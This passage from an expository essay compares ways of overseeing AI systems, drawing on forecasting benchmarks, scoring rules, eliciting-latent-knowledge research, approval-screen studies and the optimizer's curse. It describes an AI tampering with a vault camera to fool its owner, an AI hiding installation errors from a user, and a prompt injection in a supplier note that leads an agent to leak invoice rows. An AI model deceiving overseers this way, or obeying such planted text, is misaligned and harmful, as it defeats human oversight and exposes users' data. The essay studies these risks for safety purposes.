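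However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and those superforecasters and the latest models answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for the difficulty of the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute also warns that its own extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

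Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by having ten professional forecasters compete against AI bots on new questions each season. In spring 2026, 173 bots made forecasts on 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May. The table gives the score of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
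|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. With a p-value of 0.935, the professionals' lead could easily be chance. Still, four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the previous season. The result also depends heavily on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

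AI systems have done even better in an open competition. In September 2026 a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the humans who enter the Cup may not be the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches but still judges that the AI systems are now close to human performance.

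On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are about equally accurate. But few overseers are superforecasters. A superforecasting team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week to answer a question, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An overseer who has to rate thousands of actions will rely on his own quick judgment, which is probably less accurate about short-term events than a good AI system's forecast. He could ask the AI for its forecast before giving his rating.

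Some of the AI systems' apparent skill may come from copying people. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on market questions, and Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with those prices. Of 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, so the finding applies to human forecasters as well as AI. But prices exist only for events that people bet on, so an AI choosing between two replies to an angry customer has no market price to use.

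### Learning to forecast without seeing the results

A forecasting system can also be a small test of Ngo's argument, because its trainers can reward it either for being right or for reasoning well. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) chose to reward reasoning. They point out that a forecasting question may take weeks or months to resolve, and that the outcome is then weak evidence of how good the reasoning was. In a check of 150 attempts at 30 live Polymarket questions, those with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without.

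One language model, GLM-5.2, grades another as it works. The grader scores each stage of the research on its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and the accuracy of its notes. It has no information about the eventual outcome. Fabricated facts and other serious faults result in a reward of −1, regardless of the other scores.

This training improved the forecasts of a model that had already learned from examples of the research process. Its Brier score fell from 0.192 to 0.151 on ForecastBench questions and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions. A second version, trained with a different algorithm, improved much less, to 0.176 and 0.160. The human reference score on the Polymarket questions was 0.134, better than any of the AI systems' scores. The grader scored 0.174 on those questions, so the trained model forecast better than its grader did. However, the two used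 different software, and the model was already ahead before the grading began. Chai and colleagues did not train a version on outcomes for comparison, so they have shown only that a model can learn without outcomes, not that this works better.

They do give a mathematical reason why it might be. Let $R$ be the eventual result and $I$ everything known when the action is rated. The variation in results can be split into two parts:

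$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid I]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid I)\big].$$

The first part reflects differences that someone could have foreseen, and the second is luck. A rater who gives each action its correct expected result, $\mathbb{E}[R \mid I]$, removes the luck and keeps the useful information. Chai and colleagues prove a version of this for training updates, assuming the ratings are calibrated, meaning that they match the results on average.

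In the reservoir example, if the chance of a heavy storm is 25%, holding the water loses 25 on average, but any single decision to hold loses either 0 or 100. An AI learning from results would eventually see the losses average out to 25, but it would see no loss three times out of four and might need many storms to learn that holding is a mistake. An overseer who correctly forecasts 25% could tell it this immediately. But if he forecasts 5%, he will rate holding at −5 every time, and no amount of further training on his ratings will correct the error.

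Ngo's handicap is therefore largest where results are quick and plentiful, as in Go, and smallest where they are rare and depend heavily on luck.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

To rate an action, an overseer needs to know what difference it would make. Forecasting oil prices or elections doesn't directly test the ability to predict that. Forecasting the effects measured in randomised experiments, where researchers assign people to different treatments by chance, is a closer test.

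In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested how well experts could predict the results of an experiment. Thousands of online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes under different conditions, including different rates of pay and psychological encouragement. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work under 15 of these conditions. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An expert's citations, academic rank and field did not predict accuracy.

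As a group, the experts predicted the amount of effort more accurately than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. The ranking matters more for an overseer because it alone determines which action the AI takes.

Experts have done worse in megastudies, which test many interventions at once on a very large group. In one published in 2021 by Katherine Milkman and colleagues, teams of scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise among about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Of these programmes, 45% significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, but independent judges had failed to predict which would work best. The best one offered a small reward for coming back after a missed workout. In a later megastudy, Milkman and colleagues sent 22 text reminders about flu vaccination to nearly 690,000 pharmacy patients. Neither experts nor lay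 people predicted the most effective reminder, a pair of messages telling patients that a vaccine was waiting for them.

Experts can predict some effects from long experience, for example that higher pay makes people work harder. But the megastudies asked them to choose among dozens of plausible programmes whose effects were often similar. An AI with an approval target may often face this kind of choice if it discards the obviously bad options before considering the overseer's opinion.

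Language models can make these predictions too. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, which measured 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each treatment. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, and GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters. For unpublished studies, whose results could not have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90.

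GPT-4's predictions were much less accurate for another nine megastudies. Survey experiments also measure how people answer questions just after reading something, whereas an overseer usually cares about what people later do. And a high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate effect sizes, since predictions that were all twice the true effects would still have a correlation of 1 with them.

In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested forecasts that were even more like choosing between actions. They gave forecasters two ideas for AI research, such as two methods of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which would perform better in experiments. In language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A model that the team had trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs and given access to published papers was right 64.4% of the time. Ordinary models of the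 period, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. The successful model had learned from observed results, as Ngo would recommend, but the pairs it was tested on resembled those in its training. The models were also early by the standards of late 2026, so their scores may understate what current models can do without such training.

### From resolved questions to actions nobody has taken

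Forecasting contests mostly use questions about what will happen. Conditional questions are about what will happen if some other event occurs, such as how crime rates will change if a city cuts its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement and thought the AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute was working on a better measurement.

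Even a perfectly accurate answer to a conditional question may be a bad guide to choosing an action. Suppose the reservoir's records cover 100 heavy storms and 100 light ones. Light storms never cause floods. In a heavy storm, the town floods 90% of the time if the operators hold the water and 30% of the time if they release it. The operators are sensible, so they released water before 90 of the heavy storms and only 10 of the light ones.

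Floods followed 27 of the 100 releases (30% of the 90 made before heavy storms) but only 9 of the 100 decisions to hold water (90% of the 10 made before heavy storms). The chance of a flood was therefore 27% given that the operators released water and 9% given that they held it. An AI that acted on those two figures would hold water before a heavy storm, raising the risk of a flood from 30% to 90%. Floods were more common after releases because the operators released water when they expected a heavy storm. To choose well, the AI needs to know the causal effect of its own decision for a given storm.

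Ordinary forecasting contests can't score forecasts of causal effects, because only one of the possible actions is ever taken. Astral Codex Ten describes two ways around this. In the first, an AI makes a separate forecast for each combination of action and circumstances, such as the size of a storm, and compares forecasts that differ only in the action. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. In the second, which the Forecasting Research Institute is experimenting with, researchers reload a saved position in the strategy game Freeciv, change a single decision and see what difference it makes. Randomised experiments can measure the effects of actions in the real world, but only for actions that someone was willing to try.

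Long-range forecasts are harder to test. Metaculus Cup forecasts extend only about four months ahead, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. When Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked one AI system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, the system gave a 7% probability within five minutes, with detailed reasons. No one can score that answer for more than a decade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether AI systems' calibration will extend to vaguer, long-range questions.

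A forecaster at the AI company Mantic, quoted in the Hindustan Times, believes that humans are still better at forecasting years ahead, though he admits that good AI forecasters are too new for a rigorous test. Researchers could in principle run one by training an AI without any knowledge of recent decades and asking it to predict them. For some subjects, it may make little difference who forecasts. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, so neither a superforecaster nor an AI could predict next spring's storms for the reservoir's operators.

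Forecasters with a good record can also become less accurate when the future stops resembling the past. Skilled forecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the case at hand. According to Astral Codex Ten, this method has repeatedly led both human and AI forecasters to underestimate progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts attribute these underestimates to one large mistake that the forecasts shared and that may not recur, while others think the method works badly for predicting AI progress.

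An AI that acts on its forecasts can create such a break itself. A contestant who predicts the price of oil has practically no effect on it, but an AI that directs every delivery van in a city affects the traffic. If it finds that a side street saves each van ten minutes and sends all of them there, the street will jam and the forecast will be wrong, even if it was correct for any single van. People also adapt to what the AI does. If the reservoir's AI prevents floods for ten years, families may build houses on land that used to flood, and the next failure will do more damage than any record would suggest.

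The overseer's forecast can go wrong in the same way, especially if he rates each van's route separately and assumes the rest of the traffic will stay the same. He may know more than the AI about how his neighbours will respond to ten dry years, but less about how many other vans are about to get the same instruction. Forecasting contests on oil prices and elections don't measure either kind of knowledge.

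## What the overseer can check under each arrangement

Anyone's forecast of what an action will do can be wrong, so the people responsible for an AI need ways to check it. What they have to check depends on the AI's target.

An AI with an approval target chooses well if it predicts the overseer's ratings correctly and the overseer understands the actions he rates. People can test the predictions by asking him. Suppose the reservoir's AI makes a thousand decisions a year using predicted ratings, and the operator picks 59 of them at random and rates them himself. If the AI got 5% or more of his ratings wrong, the chance that all 59 would match is at most about $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. Random checks mostly land on routine decisions, so he should also look at every decision the AI took before a serious storm. The test costs more if the AI is supposed to predict what he would say after a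 week's thought with a team of assistants, because someone has to pay for that week of work.

Asking the overseer to rate an action does not show whether he understood it. If an operator thinks the chance of a heavy storm is 5% when it is really 25%, he will give the same mistaken rating when asked again, and the AI will pass the test.

With an outcome-preference target, people need to check both the AI's forecasts and the valuation it has learned. They can compare the forecasts with events. No event can prove a valuation right, but people can describe possible outcomes to those affected and ask which they prefer. If the reservoir's AI ignores flooded farms, the farmers will soon point this out. Both checks require the AI's predictions to be in terms that people understand. If the AI represents the aftermath of a storm in concepts that no human shares, a farmer cannot say whether he would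 like that outcome.

### Scoring rules and calibration

A *scoring rule* gives a forecast a number once the outcome is known. Under a *proper* scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is proper. If an AI believes that the chance of a heavy storm is 25% but reports $p$, it should expect a score of

$$0.25(1-p)^2 + 0.75p^2 = (p-0.25)^2 + 0.1875.$$

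Lower scores are better, so the AI does best by reporting 25%, which gives an expected score of 0.1875. Reporting 5% to keep the operators calm would worsen its expected score to 0.2275.

A forecaster has good *calibration* if events happen about as often as its forecasts imply, so that about a quarter of the events given a 25% chance take place. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose 25 of 100 storms are heavy. One AI gives every storm a 25% chance of being heavy. Another gives 75 of the storms a 4% chance, and 3 of those are heavy. It gives the other 25 an 88% chance, and 22 of those are heavy. Both have perfect calibration, but the first AI's Brier score is 0.188 and the second's is 0.055 (lower is better). If releasing water means a loss of 10 and a flood means a loss of 100, the first AI releases water before every storm and loses 1,000 in total. The second releases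 it 25 times, lets three floods happen, and loses 550.

A good score is evidence only about forecasts like those that have already resolved. In the van example, crossing the bridge beats the detour only if the chance of a collapse is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing this from experience with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 crossings without a collapse. Forecasts of what a rejected action would have done never resolve.

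The operator can have his own forecasts scored too, but only if he writes down a probability, because different probabilities can lead to the same rating. If he rates holding the water at −20, he may expect a 20% chance of losing 100 or a 40% chance of losing 50, so nobody can compare the rating with how often heavy storms come.

Scoring also depends on measuring the outcome correctly. If a broken sensor in the town always reads "dry", an AI that always predicts a dry reading will earn a perfect score even when the town floods.

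### The vault, the camera and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, examines a more dangerous version of the broken sensor. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to work the machinery.

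The AI predicts what the camera would show if it carried out a possible sequence of actions, and a model trained on people's judgments rates the predicted video. The AI searches for the sequence with the best rating and carries it out. The owner only needs to recognise a video in which the diamond is safe, so he does not have to understand the actions.

But some sequences of actions produce a good video and a bad result. The AI might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. The AI's forecast of the video would still be correct, so scoring the forecast against the video would not reveal the problem.

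More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable AI might defeat them all, and they think it unwise to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. They would rather ask the AI, which must in some sense "know" about the tampering to predict what a tampered camera will show. Getting it to report such facts is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

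The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on easy cases, such as those where a weaker AI operates the vault so clumsily that they can always tell what happened, and hope it will keep answering truthfully in harder cases.

At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* works out what the AI believes about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

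| What happens | What the camera shows | Does the direct translator report a diamond? | Does the human simulator report a diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after secretly altering the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases are like the first two rows, where the reporters give the same answers. Their answers differ only in the third row, but people cannot label such cases correctly because the video fools them too. If people make mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator even has an advantage, because it copies those mistakes.

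### Why better training data may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues look for ways to favour the direct translator and try to imagine a case in which each one fails. They want a method that works however the AI thinks, so they reject a method if they find one plausible failure.

For example, a trusted person could operate the vault and try to fool an observer. She knows what she did, so she can label cases that the observer would get wrong, and a reporter that imitated the observer would do badly on them. But if the operator might have exploited any of a hundred software weaknesses, a reporter could learn to imitate a very patient observer who checks all hundred. It would get every training question right but still miss tampering that relied on a fact about transistors unknown to any human.

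AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to make good predictions may take much less computing power than training an AI that can explain them. For example, a future network might predict how proteins fold without showing biologists why. If explaining everything the vault's AI knows took far more computing power than training it, a developer in a hurry might skip the explanations.

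"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters for using the AI's prediction of the final video. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the AI has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while a human simulator seems to need the predicted video to tell whether it shows the theft. The penalty can fail if the thief first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the AI can tell that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, even before it works out whether the theft takes place. A reporter under pressure to answer early could therefore learn to say that the diamond is safe.

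An AI's forecast is also harder to check when its concepts differ from the overseer's. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core problem as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The mapping is simple if the AI records what is at every point in space, because a reporter can then find the diamond by checking the points inside the vault. It is much harder if the AI predicts politics decades ahead from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy differences that people would not recognise as concepts at all.

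This matters especially when the AI is meant to learn the owner's preferences about outcomes. Those preferences are about diamonds and people, so the AI has to identify diamonds and people in its own model of the world before it can apply the preferences. If it has learned to value whatever makes the owner believe the diamond is safe, its valuation will look correct in every case he can check.

### Recent work on what a model knows

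The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal based on pairs of imaginary worlds that look identical on camera, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A reporter that simulates a human's judgment gives the same answers in both, so the trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might also earn that reward by responding to some irrelevant difference between the worlds. The center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an attempt to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. Roughly, the aim is to detect when the AI predicts the usual camera image for an unusual reason.

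A later theoretical result explains part of the difficulty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about weather reports, which give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The AI's developers can check answers about these measurements, but they have no measurement of sunshine. The AI may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, but its reward cannot depend directly on whether it was.

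Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest AI and one that says what the evaluation process would accept can behave identically in every case the developers evaluate. Both then get full marks, so the feedback gives no reason to prefer the honest one.

The theorem means that such training can't guarantee an honest system, though it might still usually produce one. The theorem also does not cover methods that examine how an AI arrives at its answers, and some experiments suggest that these can work. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes how Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. They then used probes, simple models that read information from a network's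 internal activity. Probes in the middle layers often found the correct knowledge even when the model's answer was wrong. The researchers could tell when a probe had worked because they knew the right answers, but nobody could confirm that a probe had detected a kind of tampering that no human understands.

Another approach tries to influence how the model extends what it has learned. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. In deployment, the developers ask it to respond as it would to an ideal evaluator. The training is meant to teach the model, from the differences between weak and strong evaluators, what a better one would notice. But no evaluator in training is ideal, so the method depends on the model extending the pattern correctly beyond the best of them, which the feedback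 cannot guarantee.

### Approving what looks good

An approval target appears to avoid the trouble in the vault, because the owner would rate each plan before the AI carried it out and could give a low rating to any plan he didn't understand. Christiano and colleagues agree that people could avoid the risk by not building AI systems that choose plans for their predicted results even when people can't understand the plans. They worry that such systems will be very effective, so someone will build them anyway.

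An overseer who wants the same effectiveness may start to approve plans because similar ones have worked before. But his only evidence that they worked is that the camera showed a diamond afterwards. If some of them produced that image by altering the camera, his forecast for the next plan rests on false evidence, and he may approve more tampering without ever rating a plan on its observed results.

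Giving the overseer the AI's raw data may not help. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its owner everything its camera and laser scanner record. The owner sees the same points as the drone but can't tell what objects they represent. An informed overseer, whose ratings would make the two targets agree, would also need to be able to interpret the data.

One possible remedy is to have the AI explain each action. An AI that draws a picture could point out the training images it most resembles, which would help the overseer recognise a copy. But this goal conflicts with getting a high rating for the picture, because an explanation that reveals copying will lower the rating. Training the AI to explain well therefore requires a separate reward for helping the overseer judge accurately, and that reward has to come from someone who can tell a helpful explanation from a merely persuasive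 one.

Lang and colleagues also examined what happens in the earlier example of the hidden installation error when the user becomes more suspicious. A user who thinks that an empty log may conceal a failed installation gives the AI less credit for an empty log. They calculated how suspicious the user must be before the AI no longer benefits from hiding errors, and in simulations the AI changed its behaviour at the predicted point. But suspicion can also make the AI's behaviour worse. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, so a user who doubts that the AI did the work teaches it to produce a long log that he would rather not read.

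They then ask whether the trainers could correct for what the user doesn't see. Suppose he rates a result 6 out of 10, and the trainers know he considers two explanations of what's on his screen equally likely. He might value both possibilities at 6, or one at 10 and the other at 2. His comparisons between screens would be the same in either case, so collecting more of his ratings would not show which values he holds. Feedback of this kind can leave so much uncertainty that an AI that fits all of it still acts very badly.

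Correcting for the user's limited view helped in some simple simulations. In the four cases Lang and colleagues report, ordinary training always chose the wrong action, while training that took the user's beliefs into account chose the right one in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback was not enough to determine the right action. The simulated user's beliefs were also known exactly, which would not be true of a real person. As an alternative, they suggest letting people question the AI about what they cannot see, but then people need to know that the answers are honest, so an approval target can also run into the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

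### Approval screens that state the consequence

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before they send a message, share a file or make a purchase. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a better approval screen helps people decide whether to grant it.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the user remembers where the file's contents came from.

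Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of four screens to a different group of 20. The first, the conventional screen, briefly described the action. The second added the exact file, recipient and other settings. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant ones in a statement of the consequence. Volunteers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it, but not whether this broke the rules.

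Each participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and stated how confident they were. Hossain and colleagues used these confidence ratings to calculate Brier scores.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
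| Statement of consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The statement of consequence may have reduced them further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction compared with the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the statement and 7 of 30 with the log.

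The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, and unsafe requests are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in the study. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the conventional screen with the statement of consequence would stop about three more unsafe actions and block about 58 more legitimate ones. That could be worthwhile if the unsafe actions would send out confidential records, but not if they would misfile a receipt. People who rarely see an unsafe request may also pay less attention than these volunteers did.

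The participants always saw a correct statement. In practice, the statement would come from monitoring software that records the agent's actions instead of relying on the agent's own account. In a separate test, the software detected 107 of 120 violations. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 with the full record of the agent's activity and 51 with only part of it. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people would notice a wrong statement, and they warn that a confident summary could make users too trusting.

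The statement also covers only the immediate effect of an action. It can establish that the auditor would receive the invoice rows, but the user still has to forecast whether the auditor would pass them on and how much harm that would do.

### Overseers who approve without looking

A good screen doesn't help an overseer who has stopped reading it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it. Users who must approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. They also get less practice at the underlying work, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. Some experienced programmers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

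If developers use approvals as training data, the problem could keep getting worse. A tired overseer approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. Training then favours such plans, which encourage him to look even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues support parts of this argument with research on automation and on people's use of AI, but they present the full feedback loop as a possibility they have not measured.

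A test of whether an approval-directed AI predicts its overseer's ratings would not detect the loop, because the AI predicts that the tired overseer will say yes, and he does when asked. An AI with an outcome-preference target does not aim at his approval, but his inattention also weakens oversight of that AI if his permission is the last safeguard before it acts.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with those who expect users to adapt to agents as they learned not to trust every search result. They argue that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as it works. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much.

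Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. Overseers could also record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. If that view includes a probability, someone can later score it, which tests the overseers' forecasts as well as their attention. Organisations could also watch for falling review times, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

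The most direct test they suggest is to plant known errors among the AI's outputs and see whether the overseer catches them. For example, an operator who approves a planted plan to release water into a river that is already flooding has probably stopped reading the plans. But whoever plants an error has to understand it, so an overseer could catch every planted error and still approve a plan that defeats the vault's camera in a way nobody has thought of.

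## What happens when a forecast or a valuation is wrong

No set of checks catches every mistake, so the choice between the two targets depends partly on how much damage the uncaught mistakes do. The AI can be wrong about what an action will lead to, what people value, or how the overseer would rate the action. The overseer can also be wrong about what the action will lead to.

| Mistake | Effect with an approval target | Effect with an outcome-preference target |
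|---|---|---|
| The AI forecasts the world wrongly | None, if it still predicts the rating correctly | It may take a worse action |
| The AI has learned the wrong valuation | None, because the rating reflects the overseer's own valuation | It may take a worse action, even with a perfect forecast |
| The overseer forecasts the world wrongly | The AI may take a worse action because he prefers it | None directly |
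| The AI predicts the rating wrongly | It may take an action he would have rejected | None, because it does not choose by ratings |

The reservoir's AI made the first mistake when it underestimated the storm and the second when it ignored the farms.

An operator's bad forecast can also give the AI a bad valuation. Suppose an operator holds the water because he thinks the chance of a heavy storm is 5%. An AI that puts the chance at 25%, and assumes that he does too, will conclude that he counts a flood as a loss of less than 40. Otherwise, he would have accepted the certain loss of 10 from releasing. In fact he counts it as 100. If the next storm has a 20% chance of being heavy, the AI will expect holding to lose less than 8 and will hold, although the true expected loss is 20. To avoid this, the AI has to learn what the operator believed as well as what he chose.

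The AI's bad forecasts can affect an approval target in a similar way. An operator who reads the AI's storm warning every morning before rating its plans will repeat the warning's mistakes in his ratings.

### The optimizer's curse

An AI that compares many actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value tends to pick an action it has overestimated. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that this happens even when each estimate is correct on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

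The overestimate grows with the number of options. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values for 10 and 100 options, and Max Grossmann calculates the value for 1,000.

| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that the average overestimate is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for $n$ options and errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, so each further increase in $n$ adds less.

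If the options are equally good, the decision maker is disappointed but loses nothing by choosing one over another. The curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose an AI has one familiar plan, which it correctly values at 1.5, and several untried plans that are all worth 0 but whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 untried plans, there is about a 50% chance that at least one looks better than the familiar plan. With 100, the chance is 99.9%, so this AI would make better choices if it considered fewer plans.

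When the options' true values are further apart, the decision maker picks the best one more often and overestimates his choice less. If the true values of three options are 1 apart, he picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. If they are 2 apart, he picks the best one 92% of the time and overestimates by 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original paper gave overestimates of only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

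Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what such options are usually worth. If options of a certain kind are worth $m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the adjusted estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m).$$

Suppose the AI knows that untried plans are usually worth about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It should then multiply its estimates for them by 0.2. Its estimate for the best-looking of the 100 untried plans drops from about 2.5 to 0.5, so it correctly chooses the familiar plan.

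This works only if the AI knows how large its errors are for the plans it is considering, and it can't infer that from a good record elsewhere. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, yet none of the benefit it predicts for its recommended treatment is real. The model recommends an extreme treatment that was rare in the data, so its errors on that treatment hardly affected its overall accuracy.

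### Searching with an imperfect forecast

An AI with an outcome-preference target searches for actions that its own world model rates highly, so it tends to find actions the model is too optimistic about. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that, if the AI can choose from a large enough range of policies, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all as equally good. The theorem shows that such a pair exists, but the AI might never have to choose between them. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a world model can meet a less strict standard.

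*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to move a cube. The planner sometimes chose a grasp that missed the cube, because the world model predicted that the cube would still attach itself to the arm. A better search could not have fixed this, since the bad grasp was the best plan according to the world model. The researchers instead collected the planner's failed attempts, trained the world model further on them and then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

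The arm could learn from its misses because a missed grasp does little harm and the next observation shows where the cube is. An AI managing a reservoir that wrongly expects a dam to hold may not get another chance after the dam fails.

### Searching with an imperfect valuation

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested what happens when the forecast is perfect and only the valuation is wrong. They gave simulated robots a planner with an exact simulator. At each step, the planner generated 256 possible sequences of movements and used the simulator to predict the result of each. A neural network trained on preferences between pairs of clips then scored the results. The planner averaged the sequences to choose a movement, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A harder search gave the highest scores even more weight.

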